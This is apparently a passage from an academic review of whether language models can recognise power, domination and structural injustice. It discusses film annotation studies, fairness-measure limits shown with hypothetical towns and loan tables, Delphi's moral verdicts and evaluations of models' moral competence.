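Human agreement is 0.57 and 0.44, so it might seem unfair to call a model wrong. If one annotator thinks a wife has more power than her husband and the other thinks they are equal, a model that gives either answer matches one annotator's judgment.

Disagreement between the annotators cannot explain the whole gap. If we again assume 30% chance agreement and no credit for near misses, the two annotators agree on about 70 of every 100 judgements from the French films. The best text-only model, at 0.35, matches each annotator on about 55. Even if all 55 were among the 70, the model would contradict both annotators on the other 15. It is reasonable to call those 15 answers wrong, at least by the annotators' standard. A model that sided with the annotators whenever they agreed would score higher than they score with each other.

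The human agreement figures are also uncertain because each comes from a single pair of annotators, and another pair might have agreed more or less often. The lower figure for power in Arabic could reflect the films or the two annotators, so Atif and colleagues are right not to draw conclusions about French or Egyptian culture from it.

Some of the disagreements were about the kind of power. In a film about an abusive father, one annotator saw paternal authority where the other saw domination and coercion. Both could agree that the father controls his family but disagree about whether he is entitled to. More annotators would show how common each view is, but not which is right.

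When the models' labels differed from a person's, the models most often labelled coercive or reward power as legitimate. The researchers suspect that models treat control as normal authority. The definitions may have contributed, because the example of legitimate power includes a mother making rules for her children, while the example of coercive power is a manager threatening to fire someone. A father who makes rules and threatens his children fits both. Still, a model with this tendency would judge domination poorly, since people who dominate others often hold a recognised position.

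Film scenes are probably an easy test in one respect, because screenwriters use dialogue to show the audience how characters relate to one another. The annotators judged power within each interaction, so they might have labelled a pleasant chat between a master and his slave as one between equals. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can detect power that nobody displays.

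### Signs of rank

In 2011 Philip Bramsen and colleagues used patterns of language in emails at Enron, an American energy company, to infer who ranked above whom. In 2012 Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that people with less power tend to mirror the language of people with more power. Both studies detected signs of rank in language, which are evidence of power only where people let rank affect how they write or speak.

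More recently, in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six language models roles of unequal rank, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and studied their conversations. Among people, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than those they lead. Four of the six models reproduced this pattern. In GPT-4.1's conversations, words like "I" made up 2.3% of the low-status speaker's words and 1.7% of the high-status speaker's, while words like "we" made up 2.9% and 3.7%.

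Mirroring followed rank less clearly. Vijjini and colleagues measured it with eight classes of common words, such as articles and prepositions. A speaker counts as mirroring if their use of a class is closer to what is usual for the other person's role than for their own. Low-status speakers mirrored slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. High-status speakers were more persuasive in all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points, as judged by another model.

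Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested whether a language model defers to a higher-status partner. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano read the same film review and rated how positive it was. Barkett then told them their status, showed each the other's rating and let them revise. When one copy was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. With equal status, the figures were 44% and 42%.

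But Barkett had also told the models whose judgement should take precedence. In a pilot study, the prompts gave only credentials, such as a doctorate and 18 years of experience, and the gap in deference was just 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Barkett concludes that the models were following instructions about how to weigh the two ratings rather than responding to social cues.

Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older, weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo. With no information about status, each model deferred in about 75% of trials. Barkett suggests that the models implicitly understand which is more capable, but the results don't support this, because one would then expect the weaker model to defer more. Deference may have been higher than between identical copies simply because different models disagree more often, and a model can't move towards a rating it already shares.

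Both studies mostly show models imitating the effects of power. The prompt tells each model what role to play, so the model does not have to work out who could do what to whom. The results on pronouns suggest some recognition, because a model has to distinguish principals from teachers to give them different styles of speech, but that requires only knowledge of which jobs usually rank higher. A stronger experiment would give two models equal titles and a friendly conversation, then add a contract clause that lets one dismiss the other. If the models' behaviour changed only when they could read the clause, and in the right direction, they would at least be using information about unexercised power.

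### Sandy and her landlord

Suppose that Sandy finds the money for the deposit and moves into the flat. Her new landlord mends the boiler the day she reports it and doesn't mind when the rent is a few days late. But if he can end the lease at a month's notice without giving a reason, her welfare depends on his decision and she has no comeback against it, which is the position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes. This dependence matters because Pettit includes moving home and entering contracts among the choices that a free person must be able to make securely.

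A researcher could test a model by telling this story twice and changing only the lease. In the second version, the landlord needs a good reason to evict Sandy and has to prove it in court. Everyone behaves the same in both versions, but a model that can recognise domination should rate the landlord's power over Sandy lower in the second. The researcher could then keep the legal protection and make the landlord curt, which should not raise the model's estimate of his power. If the estimate does rise, it is probably based on his manners.

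In a harder version, Sandy would have the right to a hearing but be unable to attend because she can't afford to lose a day's pay. The law would protect her on paper, but the landlord could still do much as he likes. To detect this, a model would have to combine the lease with the story's details about her job and savings. The film study gives some reason to expect mistakes here, because a landlord's power is lawful and the models tended to relabel other kinds of power as legitimate. The landlord's power may be legitimate in French and Raven's sense and still be unchecked.

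Before Sandy signs a lease, none of the suburban landlords can evict her. She can turn down any one of them but not all of them, because she and her children need somewhere to live. Nineteenth-century labour republicans made the same complaint about work, since a worker could leave one boss only by finding another. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. Pettit insists that domination requires a dominating agent, so on his view a model could be correct to label none of the landlords Sandy has yet to meet as dominating her.

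## Can structural injustice be recognised from the facts of one case?

Even if nobody dominates Sandy while she looks for a flat, she may be suffering a structural injustice in Young's sense. That depends mostly on facts outside her own life, such as how many other tenants are in her position and what the city has built. A file on her case might contain none of these facts.

### Two towns with the same table

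Suppose a town has two groups, the Blues and the Greens, and 100 people from each apply for a business loan. The bank lends to every applicant with a bookkeeping certificate and to nobody else.

| Group | Applicants | Certificate and loan | No certificate, no loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blues | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Greens | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Two histories could have produced this table. In the open town, the local college offered the bookkeeping course to everyone, and fewer Greens took it. In the closed town, the college turned most Greens away. Most people would say that the Greens in the closed town have suffered an injustice, and that those in the open town may not have.

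As with the two landlords' identical letters, no procedure that starts from the table can give the two towns different verdicts. Let *T*(*h*) be the table that a history *h* produces, and let *f* be any procedure that turns a table into a verdict. Then

*T(open) = T(closed), so f(T(open)) = f(T(closed))*

If the correct verdicts differ, *f* gets at least one of them wrong. This is true whether *f* is a statistical test, a large neural network or an experienced judge. Randomising the answer doesn't help either, because a procedure that answers "unjust" with probability *p* is wrong about the open town with probability *p* and about the closed town with probability 1 − *p*, and these add up to 1.

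A program can learn from training which history is more common. If 80 out of every 100 such tables come from closed towns, a program that labels every table "unjust" will be right 80% of the time, but it will be wrong about every open town. A person who sees only the table can do no better. People rarely notice this limit because they usually know more than the table shows, having lived in the town or talked to someone who applied to the college.

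Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proved a version of this result for tests of discrimination. They call a test oblivious if it depends only on how often each combination of group, prediction and true outcome occurs. Their own measure of fairness, equalised odds, is oblivious. For the bank, it requires that

*P(loan | Blue, would repay) = P(loan | Green, would repay)*

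and that the same equation holds for people who would not repay. Suppose that everyone with a certificate would repay and nobody else would. The bank then makes no mistakes, and it satisfies equalised odds in both towns. Another common measure, demographic parity, requires the bank to accept the same share of each group. The bank fails this test in both towns, because it accepts 60% of Blues and 30% of Greens.

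Hardt and colleagues' own example is more surprising, because the two situations differ in how the program itself treats people. They number the groups +1 and −1, and about 88% of the first group repay their loans, compared with 12% of the second. In one situation, the program does something that looks like profiling: it adds an applicant's group number to a measure of their financial record. By the paper's formulas, two applicants with the same record of 0.5, one from each group, score 1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to repayment chances of about 95% and 27%.

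In the other situation, one group is richer, but the program ignores the group and uses only wealth, which determines the chance of repayment. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that every combination of group, score and outcome is equally common in both situations. An oblivious test uses only those frequencies, so if it classifies the profiling as unfair, it must classify the use of wealth as unfair too. Access to the program's inputs doesn't help much, because the same numbers fit both situations until someone explains what they measure or what causes what.

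### One more column

Now suppose the table also records who got an offer of a place on the course.

| Town and group | Offered a place | Certificate | Certificates per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open town, Blues | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Open town, Greens | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Closed town, Blues | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Closed town, Greens | 40 | 30 | 75% |

Even a simple program can now tell the towns apart by comparing the offers. In the closed town, Greens who got a place earned the certificate more often than Blues did. If the 60 Greens without a place had done equally well, 75 Greens would have had certificates instead of 30. That estimate may be too high, because the college may have picked the most promising Greens. The certificate is a poor proxy for talent in that town, much as cost was a poor proxy for medical need.

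But the new column doesn't prove that the open town is just. Perhaps the college held every class in the evening, in a Blue neighbourhood with no late bus. Another open town might have had a good bus service and Greens who preferred other careers. Both towns would produce the same table, even with the new column, so the original argument would apply again. A program's judgement can only be as good as its record, so somebody has to know which facts to collect.

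*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a fairness criterion can distinguish Hardt and colleagues' two situations if it also uses the causal structure of the data. In the closed town, that structure would include the fact that being Green causes the college to refuse people, but somebody would first have to find this out.

### What fairness measures leave out

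Researchers have proposed more than 20 statistical measures of fairness, according to *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025). Kong follows a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in connecting three of these measures to different views of equal opportunity. Calibration requires that people with the same score have the same rate of good outcomes, whatever their group. It fits the narrow view that equally qualified people should have equal chances now, however they got their qualifications. Equal error rates fit a view that makes some allowance for past disadvantage. Demographic parity fits the broad view that people of equal ability and ambition should be equally able to realise their potential.

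On the narrow view, the bank does nothing wrong even in the closed town. On the broad view, something is wrong, but the college is the obvious place to fix it. Barocas and colleagues say that the broad view mainly concerns institutions such as schools. A measure computed from the bank's decisions does not cover those institutions.

The bank also can't satisfy every measure. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration, equalised odds and demographic parity are incompatible when the groups have different rates of good outcomes. To achieve parity in the closed town, the bank would have to lend to 30 more Greens or 30 fewer Blues. By assumption, the additional Greens would default, and the college could keep refusing Greens. The paper cites a 2022 argument by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh that fits this case. She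 holds that even a "fair" distribution may have little social significance if the underlying relations of power stay the same.

McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of adjusting predictions about which students would complete their programmes, using 168,550 records from a college in Ontario. The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two favoured groups that were already better off, because the team's versions of these methods used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The mistake is simple to fix, but doing so requires knowing which groups are disadvantaged, which can't be determined from their sizes.

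Adding variables can also hide structural injustice. Kong recounts a study of Uber drivers that attributed women's lower earnings to experience, speed and location, and concluded that neither customers nor the algorithm discriminated. Barocas and colleagues replied that women may have less experience because harassment drives them off the platform, may drive more slowly because people judge women more harshly than men for driving fast, and may avoid profitable areas because those areas are unsafe. If so, comparing only men and women with the same experience, speed and location removes differences that discrimination produced. The reply doesn't establish how much of the gap each cause explains, but the study's variables could not rule these causes out.

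Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann question a more basic assumption, that a category such as sex or race is separate from its social effects. In their view, how others treat a woman and what they expect of her are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, similarly allow that group membership may partly consist of features that influence outcomes. Suppose being Green in the closed town largely consists in being shut out of courses and trades. It would then make little sense to ask how the bank would treat a Green applicant if she were Blue but otherwise the same.

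Zhang and Hosoi also show how a lender can widen a gap while applying the same rule to everyone. In their model, each applicant has a probability *π* of repaying on time, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. An approved applicant who pays on time becomes more likely to repay in future, by an amount *k*, while one who pays late becomes less likely to, by *c* times *k*. Nothing changes for applicants who are refused. The average change for an approved applicant is therefore

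*kπ − ck(1 − π)*

Suppose *k* is 0.1 and *c* is 2. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying gains 7 percentage points on average, while one with a 70% chance gains only 1, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 26. If the lender raises the cut-off to 80%, the poorer applicant gets nothing and the gap grows to 27. Refusing both applicants would keep the gap at 20 points but would not help the poorer one. Zhang and Hosoi prove that under certain conditions every cut-off either preserves the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the worse-off group.

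Changing the penalty works better. If *c* falls to 0.5, the poorer applicant gains 5.5 points instead of 1, and the gap grows only to 23. Anyone who audited a single loan, or a single year of loans, would find a cut-off and a penalty but no one at fault. Kong describes structural inequality as systematic, institutional and durable, and only a record covering many people over a long time can show all three.

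### Measuring places as well as people

Tang and colleagues want researchers to collect facts about people's circumstances that standard datasets omit. They call these facts social determinants and set three conditions for them. The variable must describe a context, such as a neighbourhood or an institution, so that everyone in that context has the same value. Social forces, such as investment or policy, must largely explain why it varies between contexts. If researchers calculate it by averaging over the people in a context, they must not have defined that context by the characteristic they are averaging.

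| Variable | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | Sensitive attribute | It describes an individual |
| Zip code | Not a social determinant | It is a label and describes no social condition |
| Racial make-up of a redlined district | Proxy for race | Officials drew the boundary according to residents' race |
| Racial make-up of a zip code area | Social determinant | The boundary follows postal routes |
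| School funding per pupil in a zip code area | Social determinant | It meets all three conditions |

Tang and colleagues point out that a government can improve the schools or the air in a zip code, but nobody can improve the zip code itself. In Sandy's case, the wait for a housing subsidy and the supply of cheap flats near the mall would be social determinants, but her savings would not.

One objection is that a social determinant is just another sensitive attribute, which existing methods can already handle. This is right about the two towns, because any column that separates them will do. Tang and colleagues' better reply is about how to use the information. Fairness methods usually try to make a program's results similar across groups, but a two-year queue for housing needs to be shortened, and making predictions equally accurate for people inside and outside the queue would not do that.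 Similarly, some causal models use an arrow from race to education to represent everything that connects them. A government cannot use an estimate of what would happen if someone's race were different to work out what better-funded schools would achieve.

### A quota that ignores where people live

Tang and colleagues use a mathematical model of college admissions to show how a policy based only on race can create a new disadvantage. Applicants come from a rich region and a poor one. Minority applicants are fewer overall and more concentrated in the poor region. Applicants from the rich region are better prepared, but race makes no difference to preparation within either region. A selective college then reserves some places for minority applicants.

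Suppose the college has 100 places for 200 minority applicants and 800 others. If it reserves 30 places for the minority, it admits 15% of them and 8.75% of everyone else. If it also admits the same proportion of each group from both regions, a minority applicant from the rich region must be in the top 15% of minority applicants there, while a non-minority applicant from the poor region must be in the top 8.75% of non-minority applicants there.

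Who needs the higher score depends on how unequal the regions are. If people in the rich region are twice as likely to reach any given high score, then 17.5% of them reach the score that 8.75% reach in the poor region. That score is therefore lower than the one reached by the rich region's top 15%, and the applicant from the poor region faces the easier test. If people in the rich region are only 1.5 times as likely to reach a high score, the figure is 13.1%, and the applicant from the poor region now needs the higher score. In general, the applicant from the poor region avoids the harder test only if the ratio between the regions is at least

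*15 / 8.75 ≈ 1.71*

Reserving 40 places would raise this figure to 2.67. This is the paradox Tang and colleagues describe, in which greater equality between the regions makes a fixed quota more likely to put disadvantaged people outside the minority behind advantaged people within it.

However, the paradox depends on how the college fills its places. If it reserved 20 places and set one cut-off for each group, whatever the region, it would admit 10% of both groups. The minority's cut-off would usually be lower, because more of its members live in the poor region, but equal preparation across the regions would remove this difference instead of creating it.

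Tang and colleagues also deliberately leave out discrimination within a region, for example between pupils at the same school. If minority pupils in the rich region face such discrimination, a lower cut-off for them may be a fair correction. The model therefore shows that race alone can mislead about who is disadvantaged, but it is little help in deciding whether a real college should use a quota.

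### Income and breast screening

The same paper has two studies of real data. One uses the 2023 American census survey to compare African American women in different parts of California. Their median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. Race and sex are the same in all three groups, so a dataset with only those attributes would not show this variation.

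These figures are weaker evidence that places affect people's incomes. The researchers ranked areas with an index of socio-economic disadvantage, and areas where people earn little tend to rank as deprived. People who earn more can also afford to move to better areas. The comparison shows that disadvantage varies widely within a demographic group, but not how much an area contributes to that disadvantage.

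The other study uses about 54,000 breast-screening records from around 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, an American hospital network. White women in poor areas had their first screening on average more than three years later than White women in rich areas, and the medians differed by nearly five years. The network uses the same screening guideline everywhere, so different official advice can't explain the gap. Tang and colleagues suggest transport and access to care as possible reasons.

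They then simulated 100,000 women in each region, using national cancer rates, and gave 10,000 screenings to women in the poor region. The screenings led to 1,367 early detections when women there had their first screening at the current ages, and 1,461, about 7% more, when they had it at the rich region's ages. An increase is unsurprising, because the simulation counts a detection as early whenever a woman's first screening comes no later than her cancer. The size of the increase is more informative, though it depends on the simulation's simplified model of cancer. Tang and colleagues say they are not making causal claims about structural barriers.

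This caution matters for a machine meant to recognise injustice. The women may have been screened late because there were too few buses, because they couldn't take time off work, because they distrusted doctors, or for a mixture of these reasons. The data distinguish women in rich areas from women in poor ones, as the extra column distinguished the two towns, but they don't identify the cause.

### Humility about causes

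Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, discuss how much confidence an institution should place in a causal explanation of a disparity. Such explanations can be unreliable because an important cause is missing from the data, as the college's offers were from the original table, or because several causal structures fit the same data equally well. To demonstrate the second problem, they applied three methods of inferring causes to Adult, the standard dataset without addresses. Pathways that mattered for judging fairness appeared under some methods but were absent or unresolved under others.

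People can also disagree about what a variable means. In the closed town, one analyst may treat the certificate as a legitimate qualification, while another treats it as a sign of exclusion. They could agree on every number and cause and still disagree about whether the bank may use the certificate. More data would help identify a missing cause, but it couldn't fully settle this disagreement, which is partly about values.

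Zanna and colleagues recommend that analysts state their important assumptions and omissions, keep other defensible explanations open to challenge, and accept "the evidence does not settle this" as a legitimate result. They also recommend that institutions match their actions to the strength of the evidence. These recommendations apply equally to findings that nothing is wrong. For example, an analyst may find no causal path from sex to pay in one model, and a manager may then summarise this as "sex does not affect pay". The conclusion of the Uber study could easily be summarised in the same way.

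Zanna and colleagues stress that this kind of humility does not require waiting for certainty. How much evidence an institution should have presumably depends on what it plans to do. It needs much less evidence to ask the college in the closed town to publish its admissions figures than to fine the college.

### Does background knowledge help a language model?

A language model given only the original table will treat both towns alike, just as a program that reads only tables would. The language model's training text contains a great deal about segregation, discrimination and housing, but no amount of general knowledge about towns can distinguish these two, because that knowledge is the same whichever town the table came from.

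Background knowledge helps when it applies to something in the input. If the groups are "white" and "Black" and the table comes from Mississippi in 1955, anyone who knows the history will suspect the college. This is a good guess based on what is typical, but it would be wrong about an unusual town where the course was open to all. In a conversation, a model can also ask whether the college offered everyone a place. Asking is better than giving either verdict, because the answer would distinguish the towns.

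Training text probably includes many structural explanations for a model to learn from. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) examined 28 media sources on that subject and found that 25 blamed harm on current systems, such as policies and organisational cultures, while 21 blamed historical bias. Even business sources such as Forbes and McKinsey gave such explanations. The empirical research it reviewed tended to leave out causes. The sample is small and covers one subject, but it suggests that structural explanations also appear outside specialist theory.

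Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) found in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* that chatbots can explain inequality by its social and historical causes. In November 2024, they interviewed GPT-4o, DeepThink-R1, Llama 3.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about how shared cultural assumptions influence people. GPT-4o traced the racial wealth gap to slavery, segregation and discriminatory housing and labour practices. Claude 3 Opus attributed differences in school performance and careers more to systemic inequities and discrimination than to inherent abilities. DeepThink-R1 also mentioned systemic inequality, but less often and in less historical detail.

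Dunivin and colleagues emphasise that the models repeatedly gave structural explanations without being asked explicitly about historical injustice. However, the interviewer had introduced culture as the topic and encouraged the models to expand on points that interested the researchers. Claude 3 Opus first said that it should treat each person as an individual and not focus on their social group. It discussed systemic barriers facing girls in mathematics only after the interviewer prompted it to consider gender in education and suggested that gender was a useful frame.

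The interviews show that these models, now several generations old, could give structural explanations for group disparities when the conversation prompted them to. Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the models in real interactions where these issues would come up naturally.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests why an invitation might matter. The researchers asked GPT-4o to guess whether a man or a woman had written an angry review of a doctor. With an ordinary prompt, it answered "woman" for more than 90% of the reviews and was right 53% of the time, little better than chance. When the researchers told it to consider emotional expression and style, its accuracy rose to 62%. GPT-4o evidently knew something useful about how men and women tend to write, but did not apply it effectively until they prompted it to. Similarly, a model might not use what it knows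 about housing markets if someone only asks what Sandy should do next.

### From general explanations to Sandy's case

A model that attributes inequality to social structures in a discussion may still treat an individual's circumstances as a sign of ability. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested how four language models explained science and mathematics problems to students with different profiles. All four gave more complex explanations to high-income students than to low-income ones, in both Indian and American settings. For Indian profiles on one set of problems, the gap in GPT-4o-mini's explanations was 0.43 of a school grade, or 0.21 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen explanation for a high-income student would be more complex than one for a low-income student about 56% of the time.

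The difference is small, and a simpler explanation is sometimes better. But income is an unreliable guide to what an individual student can understand, and the study interprets the pattern as evidence that models use income as a proxy for capability. A model that makes this mistake could also treat Sandy's lack of savings as a sign that she is bad with money.

*Talent or Luck?* (2025) comes closer to testing explanations directly. It evaluates how language models explain the successes and failures of people with different social identities. It uses the psychologist Fritz Heider's distinction between internal explanations, which refer to a person's ability, effort or character, and external ones, which refer to their situation, such as luck, the difficulty of a task or social pressure. The distinction would help in Sandy's case, because "she spent her savings unwisely" is internal and "there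 were too few cheap flats" is external. But "she was unlucky" is also external, and Young denies that Sandy's trouble is just bad luck, so a test for structural injustice would have to count luck-based explanations separately from other external ones.

Such a test could give a model the story of Sandy's search and ask why she is about to become homeless, without mentioning justice, inequality or housing policy. One version would keep Young's details about the housing market, subsidies and deposits. In another, Sandy would do the same things, but the city would have plenty of affordable flats and she would happen to find one of the few landlords who want a large deposit. A model that recognises structural injustice should explain her trouble by the housing market in the first version and mostly by bad luck in the second. If a third version left out the facts about the city, the model's answer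 should be either that there isn't enough information to choose between these explanations or a question about the housing market.

Researchers could then add that the city has enough money to house everyone in Sandy's position but has decided not to, which would make the injustice avoidable in McKeown's sense. If a model can recognise this, its answer should now include the city's decision as well as the shortage of flats.

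## Do models judge new cases, or repeat the moral language they were trained on?

A language model that reads Sandy's story and calls it an injustice may only be repeating Iris Marion Young. Her lecture, her book and many commentaries on them are probably in its training text. The same is true of most cases that philosophers often discuss, including Thomson's violinist, so a correct verdict on a famous case is very weak evidence that a model weighed the case itself.

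A model can also get an unfamiliar case right by association, since stories that mention a single mother and an eviction date usually favor the tenant. To distinguish such a model from one whose answer depends on who did what and why, researchers need cases where the two would give different answers.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues proposed ways of finding such cases. Their main distinction, as co-author Joshua May explained to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, is between producing morally appropriate answers (moral performance) and producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (moral competence). Tests that measure only performance face what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as the possibility that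 a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

### Telling judgement from repetition

Haas and colleagues want test questions that no model has seen, written so that the obvious association leads to the wrong answer. One of their examples involves artificial insemination within a family. *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb's page for a Stanford course, gives a matched pair of cases on this theme. In both, a man does not know he is infertile, and his father agrees to help him and his wife have a child. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Both versions resemble stories about incest, so a model that relied on the resemblance would condemn both, while one that considered deception and consent should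 treat them differently.

Only some details of a case should change a moral judgment. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week should make no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest designing each question so that researchers can vary both kinds of detail. They also suggest varying the format, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

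Testing a model requires both kinds of change. A system that called every act wrong would never change its verdict, so it would pass every test with an irrelevant change and fail every test with a relevant one. A system that tossed a coin would give the same verdict on both cases in about half of the pairs with an irrelevant change, and would get both verdicts right in about a quarter of the pairs with a relevant one.

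People also disagree about which changes are relevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several that affect human verdicts, including how close the people involved are to one another and how emotionally striking the case is. Moral theories differ on whether it matters that the person you could save is your cousin, so a researcher can't mark a model wrong on such a case without taking sides. Haas and colleagues accept that better test design won't solve this, and suggest a global effort to write evaluations for particular cultures.

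Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking a model for its reasons and checking whether they predict its later verdicts. Suppose a model judges an eviction wrong and gives the tenant's lack of warning as the reason. It should judge an otherwise identical eviction with six months' notice less harshly. If it doesn't, either the lack of warning did not matter much to its verdict or it applies the reason inconsistently. Researchers can run this check without knowing the right verdict, but passing it would not prove that the stated reason produced the first verdict.

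Until recently, few studies did any of this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' ethics from 2020 to 2025. Sixty-six used a fixed set of cases, which may have been in later models' training data, and 52 scored verdicts against a reference answer. Only 28 measured consistency. About half asked for justifications, but according to *Position* (2026), such studies usually check these for surface faults and don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision. Three tested whether a model can recognize that it needs more information, as it should when given the table of loans from the open and closed towns.

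### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi on a public website. Visitors typed in an act and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as "it's rude". Its developers trained it on 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and gave it no moral theory. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the judgements came from existing collections about everyday situations.

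Delphi often handled added context well. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It also labelled ignoring a phone call from the boss acceptable if the person was in a meeting, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*.

Visitors soon found stranger verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi found it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children and okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million. It objected only at $15 billion. A millionfold increase should matter to anyone weighing the case, but it hardly affected Delphi's verdict. Yet replacing one word with a similar one could change the verdict. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called "becoming a robot" bad and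 "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts without much effort, and the institute added a disclaimer within days.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole Delphi project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021, revised 2022). Delphi's developers had described it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it recorded what people think without judging what is right. Talat and colleagues replied that Delphi's verdicts on new cases are normative claims. Suppose 60 of 100 people think it wrong to read a partner's messages and 40 think it acceptable. A descriptive account would include both numbers, but Delphi would output "it's wrong", which treats the disagreement as settled.

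In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues raise a related objection to treating accurate prediction as moral skill. They imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger, and its perfect predictions would not make it good at mathematics.

### The developers' later account

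*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller and more cautious account. On examples kept out of its training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' label 92.8% of the time. The general-purpose models GPT-3 and GPT-4, given no examples to follow, matched it 60.2% and 79.5% of the time. All three models are now several generations old.

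Delphi's data contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday life, so many held-out cases must closely resemble a training case. But Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, so near-copies in this data can't explain most of its accuracy. However, it was built on a language model already trained on a great deal of ordinary text, which may have contained similar judgements. Some of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 probably comes from learning how these particular crowdworkers tend to answer.

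Jiang and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts. Whenever a detail shifted people's judgement, Delphi's answer shifted in the same direction. A system that only recognised the main verb could not have followed these shifts. Agreement fell to 74.5% when they also counted the size of the shift.

Wording mattered more when the team tested Delphi on human rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was highest, at about 6%, for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's hopes for a fairer world as well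 as the facts of the present one. That may be true, but a claim about human rights already concerns how people should be treated, so adding "should" ought to make little difference.

Jiang and colleagues now present Delphi as half of a method. In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgements. He later added that principles of justice must be able to correct those judgements, since a whole population can share a prejudice. Following both ideas, the team built a hybrid system. It breaks a case like "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole. It also adds rules such as "do not kill", marks which judgements contradict each other, and looks for the final verdict that leaves the least contradiction. Guarini had suggested adding a second system to his own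 network for a similar purpose.

This answers the complaint about shared prejudice better than it answers Talat and colleagues, because developers who choose rules to override the crowd's judgements are deciding which moral judgements are correct.

### Advice that people prefer

General-purpose chatbots soon gave much longer and more persuasive moral advice than Delphi's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how people rated such advice, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first, raters found a GPT model's moral explanations slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas that readers had sent to "The Ethicist", a *New York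 Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

Ratings like these measure how good advice seems to readers, and style may account for some of the result. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this argument about an earlier study, in which people compared ten pairs of answers by undergraduates and ChatGPT. Each dilemma also had only one version, so the raters could not see whether GPT-4o would have given the same fluent advice if a crucial detail had been different.

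### Saying no

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) varied the question in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An early version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which newer models have long since replaced. The first study compared models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of 285 people chosen to represent the US population. When a dilemma set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When it set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models usually preferred doing nothing to acting. This preference, called omission bias, was stronger in the models than in people.

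The second study, which was preregistered and had 490 participants, separated a preference for inaction (omission bias) from a habit of saying "no". Suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time to "Would you report your colleague?" and 50% of the time to "Would you keep quiet?" It then chooses inaction 90% of the time under the first wording and 50% under the second. The average, 70%, reflects a preference for inaction, but the 40-point gap is due to the wording. A researcher who asked only the first question would greatly overestimate the omission bias.

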